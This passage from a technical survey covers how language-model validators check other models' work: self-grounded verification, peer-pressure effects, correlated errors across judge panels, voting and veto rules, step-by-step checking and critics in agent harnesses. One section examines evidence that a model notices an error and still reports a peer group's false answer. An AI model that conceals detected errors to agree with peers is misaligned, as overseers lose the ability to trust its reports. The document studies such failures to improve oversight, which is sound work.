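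Their remedy, self-grounded verification, uses two separate requests. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a successful attempt would involve. In the second, it receives that description and the full record of the attempt, then gives a verdict. If the task is to buy the cheapest phone case of a certain kind, the description might include sorting the results by price. If the record shows the agent buying the first search result without sorting, the validator has a reason to object.

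Andrade and colleagues tried this on 14 model configurations. The table gives results for five of them, in percent.

| Validator | Failures caught, one step | Failures caught, two steps | Successes accepted, one step | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34 | 51 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 87 |
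| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

The catch rate rose for all 14 configurations, by 8 to 25 percentage points. Thirteen of the 14 also accepted fewer successful attempts, but by no more than 6 points. GPT-4.1 Mini caught 25 more of every 100 failures and wrongly rejected 4 more of every 100 successes.

Even with two steps, GPT-5 still accepted 13% of the failed attempts, GPT-4.1 Mini 35% and Gemini 2.5 Lite 49%. Andrade and colleagues found that the remaining errors often came from trouble relating images to text, which a better description of success would not fix.

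Some of the new false alarms may be justified. In one shopping task, the agent bought the first search result without checking that it was the cheapest. The benchmark's script counted the attempt as a success, but the two-step validator rejected it. As with Trace B, the rejection is an error only if the result matters and the way the agent reached it doesn't.

The two-step method's gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation. Andrade and colleagues compared the method with other ways of improving a validator, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks. A validator that reasoned briefly before its verdict caught 47% of the failures. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised this only to 48%, probably because a single verdict on a failed attempt was about as likely to be wrong as right, so voting couldn't help much. The validator caught 53% with criteria people had written for the benchmark,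 55% with extended thinking, and 71% with the two-step method.

The model performed worse when it described success and judged the attempt in a single step rather than in separate requests, because it tended to fit the description to the attempt. An operator who adds "first list the criteria" to an existing prompt may therefore get little of the benefit.

Better validation also improved the agents' own performance. On the web tasks, an agent working alone succeeded 45% of the time. Feedback from an ordinary validator raised this to 46%, and feedback from a two-step validator raised it to 54%, using 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On the computer tasks, the three figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. A validator that rarely objects gives the agent little to correct, so the two-step validator's higher catch rate probably explains the gain.

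These results rule out the explanation that, in this setting, agreement bias occurs because the agent's fluent prose persuades the validator. They also show that models can often state what success requires but don't apply it to finished work. It remains uncertain whether the method works as well on written arguments. For Trace A, which doesn't correct for the overlap and gets 83, a description of success would probably mention counting the multiples of 6 only once. It would help less with Trace B, which uses the right method but gets two of the counts wrong.

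### Noticing an error without reporting it

A validator that approves a false step may have missed the error, or detected it and approved the step anyway. Shehata and Li argue that GPT-5.4 often did something like the second, working out the correct identifier and then reporting the one attributed to the group.

Shehata and Li's evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. A judge model from a different family, which was not told the condition, rated from 1 to 5 how many of the three log facts each trace cited. For GPT-5.4 on the SWE-bench texts with two reviewers, the average was 3.40. Shehata and Li divided this by 5 to get 0.68, then subtracted the accuracy of 0.23. They interpret the remaining 0.45 as correct derivations that the model made and then discarded.

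This calculation overstates what the traces show. The scale starts at 1, so a trace that cites no facts still scores 0.2. Starting the scale at zero would lower the figure from 0.68 to about 0.60. The figure also compares two averages, which may not describe the same traces, and a model can quote all three facts without drawing the conclusion from them.

The judge also rated whether each trace identified the contradiction between the logs and the suggested identifier. This score fell from 4.84 without reviewers to 1.63 with two reviewers, where 1 means the trace missed the contradiction entirely. So GPT-5.4's traces typically cited part of the evidence but did not mention the conflict. That looks more like a failure to connect the evidence with the group's claim than a decision to hide the answer. Shehata and Li say that models "deliberately" report falsehoods in such cases, but these scores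 only weakly support that claim.

However, a trace doesn't record everything a model works out. On the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4's traces scored only 1.07 for citing evidence when the prompt mentioned no reviewers, yet every answer was correct. The model must have followed the facts without writing them down. A trace that doesn't mention an error therefore doesn't prove that the model missed it. Shehata and Li draw the same conclusion and recommend measuring what a model normally writes down on each kind of task before using its traces to detect outside influence.

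Other researchers have looked at activations, the numerical values a model computes as it processes text. Shehata and Li cite 2026 studies by Hu and by Kumarappan and Mujoo, which found that simulated disagreement from peers suppresses internal features linked to sound reasoning. If so, peer pressure can interfere with a model's reasoning as well as with what it reports. Shehata and Li also cite work in which models outwardly agreed with their peers while their reasoning still contained the correct derivation. Both failures may well occur, perhaps in the same model on different tasks.

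An operator usually can't see a model's activations but can still narrow down the cause. The table shows how to interpret a validator's behavior on Trace B.

| What the validator does | Most likely failure |
|---|---|
| Answers 34 when asked only for the number of multiples of 3 | It can't detect the error |
| Answers 33 to that question, but its review of the trace never questions 34 | It missed the error in context, or did not write it down |
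| Writes that the count should be 33, but accepts the trace | It noticed the error and did not act on it |
| Rejects the trace, then accepts it after reading a peer's approval | The peer's message changed its verdict |

If the validator never questions the count of 34 in its review, the operator can start a new session and ask it to name the weakest step, without asking for a verdict. If it names the count, it can find the error in context, and asking for a verdict probably contributed to the miss. If the review contains the correct count but the validator still accepts the trace, the operator can have the program reject any work with an unresolved objection. Asking the validator to think harder is unlikely to help in this case, since it has already found the error.

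A researcher with access to the validator's activations could also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a trace contains an error. If the probe detected errors in traces that the validator accepted, this would suggest that the activations contain information about those errors. But the probe might be responding to something that merely accompanies errors, such as longer or more hesitant text. Even if the information is there, the model may not use it to reach its verdict.

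### When deferring to a peer is right

A validator should change its verdict when another agent presents a better argument, so not every switch toward that agent's answer is a sign of bias. To tell which switches are justified, the operator needs labelled items on which the other agent is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

When a validator and a peer disagree about whether to accept an item, exactly one of them is right. Let d⁺ be the share of all items on which only the peer is right, and d⁻ the share on which only the validator is right. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be how often the validator switches to the peer's verdict in each case. If it switches only when the two disagree, its accuracy changes by

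Δ = s⁺·d⁺ − s⁻·d⁻

Suppose the validator, working alone, is right on 80% of items and the peer on 90%. Only the peer is right on 14% of items (d⁺), and only the validator is right on 4% (d⁻). If the validator switches to the peer's answer in half of each group, it gains 7 points of accuracy and loses 2, a net rise of 5. But it isn't telling good reasons from bad ones, because it switches just as often when the peer is wrong as when the peer is right. If the peer were right on only 70% of items, with d⁺ and d⁻ reversed, the same switching rate would lower the validator's accuracy by 5 points.

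A validator that switches 80% of the time when the peer is right and 10% of the time when the peer is wrong would gain 10.8 points with the stronger peer and 1.8 with the weaker one. The gap between s⁺ and s⁻ therefore shows whether the validator can tell when to defer. Shehata and Li's experiment can't measure this gap because its reviewers were never right. Wynn and colleagues counted switches in both directions, but a full test would also record whether the peers' reasoning was sound.

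Even a more accurate peer can make a validator worse at catching errors. Suppose 7.5% of items are faulty and the peer is the validator from the earlier example, which catches only 25% of faulty items but is right on 90.7% of all items. A stricter validator that accepts 80% of correct items and catches 60% of faulty ones is right on only 78.5% of all items. If it always defers to the peer, its accuracy rises by about 12 points, but its catch rate falls from 60% to 25%. The operator should therefore calculate the switch rates separately for faulty and correct items.

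Deferring to the solver is harder to defend. A solver in effect votes to accept every item it submits, so its vote doesn't help separate faulty items from correct ones. A validator that always defers to the solver catches no errors, however good the solver is. The solver's past accuracy is a reason to expect fewer errors, but the pipeline could use that record without running a validator.

Varying the peer's message can show whether the validator responds to reasons or only to the existence of another opinion. The operator can give the validator the same items with a bare verdict, with the verdict and a sound explanation, and with the verdict and an explanation that contains a false step. A validator that weighs reasons should switch to the peer's verdict more often when the explanation is sound than when there is none, and a flawed explanation should not make it switch more often. If both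 explanations persuade it equally, it is probably responding to how the argument reads rather than to whether it is sound.

Sometimes the peer has information that the validator lacks, such as a test result or the contents of a document. The validator may then be right to defer even if it can't follow the peer's argument. Passing on the test result or document itself is safer, because the validator can then check it instead of relying on the peer's account.

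## Using a different model or a panel as the check

Validators can miss the same error even if they never read each other's verdicts. For example, if three validators check Trace B only by comparing its answer with their own, all three will accept it because its two errors cancel out.

Shared errors have other sources too. Models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge or find the same bad argument plausible. The validators in a pipeline also usually get the same instructions, and if those don't mention missing cases, perhaps no validator will look for them.

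*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company shared a larger share of their errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

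Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. Whatever its cause, the overlap lets errors through. Suppose a validator solves each question itself and gets half of the solver's missed questions wrong too. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, the validator accepts 30% of the solver's errors. If they matched in only a third, it would accept 17%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

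### Effective panel size

The effective panel size measures how much shared errors reduce the information in a panel's verdicts. It depends on the correlation between the validators' errors, ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

Suppose each of n validators errs on a share p of items, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Count an error as 1 and a right verdict as 0. Each validator's error then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρ·p(1 − p). The variance of the sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

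Var = (p(1 − p)/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent validators, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent validators that would produce the same variance:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of similar validators has a ceiling however many members it has.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies this formula to models that choose the better of two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their average error correlation was 0.206, so the effective size was 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and an effective size of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error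 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since the average correlation between frontier judges was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective size does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their results on 400 response pairs show that the effective size leaves out how accurate the judges are.

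| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Effective size | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven models, frontier and open | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the smallest effective size had the most accurate majority. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the open ones, the mixed panel of eleven did best.

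Two panels with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation can have different majority-vote error rates. For example, three validators might each err on 10 of 100 items, with every pair sharing 4 errors. If all three share the same 4 errors, the majority is wrong on 4 items. If each pair shares a different 4, the majority is wrong on 12, which is worse than any validator alone. The pairwise correlation is 0.33 and the effective panel size is 1.8 in both cases.

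Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to checking a step. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for nine independent judges is less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

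The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to infer their error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. The correct labels in this study are the majority opinions of 100 people, and a third of the items were chosen because people disagreed about them, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

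### Why some studies find little overlap

A study of rubric checking seems to contradict these results. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met one written requirement. Across 2,458 cases with human labels, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records.

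Part of the contrast between the studies comes from their use of different measures. An overlap figure like this is usually the number of errors two models share divided by the number of errors either one makes. Independent models that each err on 7% of items would overlap by only about 4%, so 16% is well above chance. If the models' published balanced accuracies are treated as plain accuracies, the two overlaps correspond to correlations of roughly 0.22 and 0.24, and three such models have an effective size of about 2. Conversely, the correlation of 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok corresponds to an overlap of about 42%. Using the same measure narrows the gap between the studies but leaves a real difference.

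Wrong labels may explain some of the rest. When a label is wrong, accurate judges all disagree with it, which looks like a shared error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges that independently erred on 5% of items would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation in their main panel. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the result is weak evidence about frontier judges. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, had two groups label every case, and rechecked the cases where the groups disagreed.

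The models also made different kinds of errors. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two models were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict validator mostly raises false alarms and a permissive one mostly accepts faulty work, so their errors fall on different items. This lowers the overlap across all errors, but it doesn't show whether the models catch different faulty items. For a validator panel, the overlap should be calculated on the faulty items alone.

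Rubric checking doesn't always produce low error overlap either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. These were selected errors, and many were ratings on a scale, where the models tended to score lower than people did. Still, letting Jev decide the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with confidence thresholds chosen using the correct answers.

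### Pairing two different models

A validator from a different model family than the solver usually helps more than one from the same family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measured a validator's gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share the solver gets right without a check. The gain was largest across families, smaller within a family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Newer models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they already do so while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models.

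These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, scored on final answers, so the results don't measure how well the validators caught bad reasoning behind a correct answer. On the olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues used, a validator's strength mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one it checked. GPT-5 caught Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors about as often as Gemini itself did, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, also from another company, caught far fewer.

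In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun tested whether two reviews find more errors when they come from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

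The result doesn't show that the gain came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. Of the 145 errors in items where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82. That gain of 4.1 percentage points has an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

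Some evidence suggests that the two models noticed different errors. Two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% for two reviews by different models. But Claude and GPT-5.4 together still missed 65 errors, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses had been independent.

Several other problems make the 14-point difference uncertain. Song is the only author, and the Claude reviews come from earlier work whose raw model output no longer exists. The headline figures use one run of each reviewer. Across the possible combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0–42.7%. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The error descriptions were in Korean, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the headline run were in English, so the program may have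 missed some of Claude's correct findings.

### Majority votes and vetoes

The mixed pair gets credit for an error if either reviewer finds it. In an accept-or-reject check, the equivalent rule lets either validator veto the work. Larger panels can require more than one vote to reject, and that number matters a good deal when most validators accept too much.

Jain and colleagues tested voting rules on their 14 validators of programming feedback. Requiring a majority to reject a comment caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, fewer than some validators caught alone. Requiring only four votes to reject caught 30.9%. The table compares these rules with a veto by any one validator and with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the validator with the highest catch rate.

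| Rule | Invalid comments caught | Valid comments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A majority rejects | 19.2% | not reported |
| At least four reject | 30.9% | 95.5% |
| At least one rejects | 71–74% | at least about 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 83.8% |

The 14 validators unanimously approved about 58% of the valid comments, so a one-vote veto would reject up to 42% of them. The figure may be lower because some validators gave no usable verdict on some comments.

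The four-vote veto catches about 140 of the 453 invalid comments and rejects about 248 of the 5,520 valid ones. A one-vote veto would catch roughly 180 to 195 more invalid comments but could reject about 2,070 more valid ones, or around 11 for each additional catch. It would still miss 26–29% of the invalid comments, because no validator caught them. If each validator independently missed 75% of invalid comments, all 14 would miss the same one less than 2% of the time.

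Jain and colleagues chose the four-vote threshold because it gave the best estimates of solver quality on their labelled data. A pipeline that filters individual items may need a different threshold.

Missing verdicts also affect the rules differently, because a missing verdict acts as a rejection only under a rule that counts votes to accept. Before the researchers repaired malformed outputs, the majority rule misestimated one solver's quality by 14.8 points. The repairs cut that rule's largest error to 4.8 points but hardly changed the results of the four-vote veto.

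The same trade-off appears when one validator checks a proof several times. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the system accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. Each added run can only turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the system catches more flawed proofs but also rejects more correct ones. If each run rejects 4% of correct proofs and the runs' false alarms are independent, five runs reject 18% and ten reject 34%. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a version that uses less compute. It checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first reported error. Three rounds take at most seven checks.

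With a majority rule, repeated votes from one model mostly remove random variation. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Further votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

A pipeline can also reserve an extra check for items where it might change the outcome. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that in a panel with an odd number of judges, replacing one vote can change a majority verdict only if the verdict was decided by a single vote. By the same reasoning, if four rejections veto an item, replacing one vote can change the outcome only when three or four validators reject it. Checking only these items saves money, but it can't catch errors that the whole panel approved.

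### Examining where traces diverge

A vote discards the reasons behind it, so two agents with the same bad argument outvote one with a good argument. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose a system called AgentAuditor that compares the arguments. It combines the traces of several solvers, rather than the verdicts of several validators, and works as follows:

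1. It splits each trace into steps and merges steps with similar meaning, which produces a tree with a fork wherever the traces diverge.
2. At each fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.
3. The auditor picks the branch with the better support and moves on to the next fork, until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches and choose among them at the end.

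Suppose three solvers count the multiples of 2 or 3 up to 100. Two forget the overlap and answer 83, as in Trace A, and the third answers 67. A majority vote picks 83. All three traces contain the same counts, 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, so the auditor only has to decide whether to subtract the 16 numbers in both groups from the sum.

The auditor might still favor the more popular branch. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, varying how many agents supported each so that popularity didn't predict which branch was correct.

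AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer when the majority was right, and when the majority was wrong but at least one solver was right.

| Method and benchmark | Majority wrong, a minority right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor, grade-school math | 65.4% | 97.3% |
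| Judge reading whole traces, grade-school math | 6.7% | 89.6% |
| AgentAuditor, competition math | 81.8% | 91.7% |
| Judge reading whole traces, competition math | 72.7% | 83.3% |

AgentAuditor sometimes overturns a correct majority, so it beats voting only if wrong majorities with a correct minority are common enough. Based on the rates in the table, it needs at least one such case for every 24 correct majorities on grade-school math, and about one for every ten on competition math. It also used 45% fewer tokens than the judge that read whole traces, because it read only the parts that differed.

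The tests used only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit was smaller for the stronger ones. On grade-school math it was 3.3–4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4–0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If every solver makes the same mistake, the tree has no fork at that point, so the auditor never examines the mistake.

The step that merges text with similar meanings might also treat "There are 33 multiples of 3" and "There are 34 multiples of 3" as the same statement, since they differ by one digit. That would remove the fork that separates a sound solution from Trace B. The published scores wouldn't reveal this, because both solutions end in 67.

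When validators disagree, an operator could use the same idea by showing another model the disputed step, the steps before it, and the reasons for and against it, instead of counting votes. Yang and colleagues did not test this use, and a fluent argument might sway the extra model as it might any other validator.

### Choosing one validator, a mixed pair or a panel

An operator can choose among these arrangements by running each candidate separately on the same labelled items and recording which errors it misses. Suppose validator A misses 90 of 300 faulty items, and a second run of A catches 10 of those 90. If validator B catches 30 of them, it is the better second check, even though it misses 150 of the 300 when run alone.

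B also adds false alarms. Suppose A accepts 95% of correct items and B rejects 3% of those. If the 300 faulty items are part of a set of 4,000, B catches 30 more of them but also raises about 105 more false alarms. In a set of 1,000, it raises about 20 more for the same 30 catches. A second validator is therefore easier to justify when the solver is often wrong or when a missed error has serious consequences.

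One strong validator is a sensible default if it catches clearly more errors than the alternatives and the alternatives catch few of the errors it misses. The best judge in Kohli's study matched or beat the panel of nine, but Kohli identified it after scoring all the judges, and the best judge varied by dataset. An operator should choose the validator using one part of the labelled set and measure its performance on the rest. Without labelled items, an operator can't reliably pick the best validator, and a panel gives some protection against a bad choice.

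A mixed pair makes most sense when two models from different families are about equally strong, or when the current validator comes from the solver's own family. A pair has no majority when the two models disagree, so the operator has to decide what happens then. Rejecting the item catches the most errors. Sending it to a person or a stronger validator costs more but avoids some false alarms.

A larger panel needs enough labelled items to set its voting threshold, and its benefit levels off quickly. In Kohli's panel, five of the nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's effective size. If every candidate judge misses the same faulty items, adding more of these judges won't help. The operator then needs a check that works differently, such as a program that counts the multiples of 3.

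## Making the validator examine each step

An operator can affect how closely an existing validator examines each step by changing the verdict it has to give, how long it reasons, how much of the trace it reads at once, and whether it can run anything. Some of these changes take little effort to try.

### Labelling every step or naming the first false one

A pipeline can find the first false step by asking the validator for that step's number, or by having the validator label every step and a program pick the first one labelled wrong. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods on the 23 language models they ran on Hard2Verify, their benchmark of olympiad-level solutions.

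Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for this task from 52.5 to 62.8, and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. But the score fell from 45.2 to 33.6 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and from 21.3 to 11.9 for GPT-4.1. Overall, 12 models did better and 11 did worse. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps well.

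The two rates that make up balanced F1 suggest another explanation. The table gives these rates in percent, worked out from the published scores.

| Validator | First false step found, asked directly | First false step found, all steps labelled | Correct solutions accepted, asked directly | Correct solutions accepted, all steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
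| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39.9 | 42.4 | 52.4 | 90.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 30.4 | 20.3 | 88.1 | 97.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 81.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 6.3 | 92.9 | 97.6 |

Gemini's whole gain came from fewer false alarms. It flagged errors in 20 of the 42 correct solutions when asked for the first false step, but in only 8 when it labelled every step, though it then found slightly fewer of the first false steps. Asking for the first false step may lead a model to name one even if there is none. The weaker models also raised fewer false alarms when they labelled every step, but they had raised fewer to begin with, and some of them found far fewer errors. GPT-4.1, for example, found the first false step in 10 of the 158 faulty solutions when it labelled every step, down from 19.

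Pandit and colleagues advise trying both formats on each validator, which seems right because the effect is large and its direction is hard to predict. The operator should compare the two rates separately, because a higher balanced F1 may not mean that the validator finds more errors.

### Longer thinking and repeated checks

Some models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Pandit and colleagues varied it for three models and measured balanced F1 on individual steps.

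| Validator | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 85.8 |

The 20-billion-parameter model at high effort beat the 120-billion-parameter model at medium effort, so an operator should try a higher effort setting before paying for a larger model.

Combining many short checks did not work as well as one long check. Pandit and colleagues collected 32 low-effort checks of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, then took a majority vote on each step using 4 to 16 of them. The score barely changed from 59.7. They argue that a validator has to work through the steps in order, so more time to think about each step helps more than additional rushed checks.

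Repeating the check can help more if a single reported error is enough to reject a proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reports that this rule improves verification more efficiently than longer thinking, though it adds false alarms.

### Checking steps separately

A validator that has to label 12 steps in one reply may still skim some of them. The operator could prevent this by checking each step in a separate request, and could reject the trace if any step fails. The chance of rejecting a sound trace then grows with the number of steps.

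Suppose the validator wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. It accepts a correct 12-step trace only if it accepts all 12 steps, which has a probability of 0.95¹², or 54%. It therefore wrongly rejects the trace 46% of the time. For a false-alarm rate f per step and n steps, the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct trace is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To keep this below 5% for 12 steps, f has to be below about 0.43%.

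Now suppose one of the 12 steps is false and the validator has a 60% chance of catching it. The trace passes only if the validator misses that step and approves the other 11, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.95¹¹, or 23%. The validator therefore rejects 77% of faulty traces and 46% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is 77.5% on single steps but about 66% on whole traces.

In practice, false alarms are not independent. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct steps, and solutions averaged about nine steps. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have rejected about 40% of the correct solutions, but it rejected only 14%. Some of its false alarms probably clustered in the same solutions, and others fell in solutions that also had real errors. GPT-5 also labelled all the steps in one reply, so its labels could influence each other.

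Yeadon and colleagues tested sending the validator a separate request for each step in their 237 physics traces. Each request included only the problem and the trace up to and including that step. They instructed the validator to assume that the earlier steps had already been checked and to decide whether the first error appeared in the current one. They counted a trace as flagged if the validator flagged any step.

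The eight validators did slightly worse when they checked one step at a time than when they read the whole trace without a reference answer. Their average balanced accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.4%, and the share of faulty traces in which they named the first false step fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. The published averages imply that they missed more of the faulty traces but accepted about 65% of the clean ones under both conditions, so extra false alarms don't seem to explain the drop. Results varied widely between models. Checking one step at a time, Claude Fable 5 accepted 96.7% of the clean traces, while DeepSeek V4-Flash flagged about 82% of them.

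The validators probably missed more errors because they couldn't see the later steps. A later contradiction or an implausible final answer can show that an earlier step was wrong. Yeadon and colleagues point out that their test changed several things at once, so it can't isolate this effect. A pipeline that checks finished traces can show the validator the whole trace and still require a label for each step.

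*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a way to check the parts of a proof separately without losing the context they need. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The validator checks one block at a time. It takes the conclusions of earlier blocks as given, but checks that the current block meets the conditions for using them. A final model call matches the validator's objections to steps in the original proof and can set aside trivial ones.

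In one example, from a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, an early lemma established that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later step treated the lemma as proof that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The validator caught the mismatch, which is easier to see when the earlier conclusion is written out beside the new one.

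The tests mainly used GPT-5.4 mini, with up to eight runs per proof, and counted an objection if any run raised it. On Hard2Verify, the block method and an ordinary whole-proof check both caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, the block method caught clearly more errors than the whole-proof check did. It may help more on papers because they are long, and models often handle long inputs less well.

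The rewriting step adds its own risk. If a model rewrites Trace B, the solution whose two counting errors cancel, it might silently replace 34 with 33, and the validator would then approve a block that the solver never wrote. The system can compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair differences, but a model also makes that comparison and could miss the change.

### When to check an agent's work, and what to show the critic

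A validator for software can run the code as well as read it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways to organize such checks. A harness is the program that gives an agent its instructions and tools and decides when the agent has finished.

The experiment covered seven coding models, with three attempts per task, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug fixes in real software projects. With no added check, the agents solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the change in these solve rates in percentage points, as a range over the designs of each kind, and the cost as a multiple of the cost with no added check.

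| When the check happens | Who checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost (Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | The agent | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08, 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | The agent | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12, 0.85–0.89 |
| When the agent tries to finish | The agent | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76, 1.48–1.56 for designs that reject the work |
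| Before the harness accepts the work | A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25, 1.00–1.04 |

The separate critic was the best choice overall. Some of the checks at the end told the agent that an automated check had found its work incomplete, whether or not it was. This raised accuracy in most cases, but the message didn't identify a specific fault to fix, and the agent typically took another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench.

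The critic started with a fresh context and had access to the agent's working environment. It could run its own tests but not change the work. It was prompted to work out the expected results from the task, without using the agent's method, and to treat anything it couldn't confirm as not done. If it objected, the agent got the critic's findings and one chance to revise.

In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates on lines containing an IP address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but when the critic tried a line with the date before the address, the pattern missed it. In another task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python. The critic tested a transfer larger than the account balance and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original left out, which broke the file format. Both agents fixed the fault and passed.

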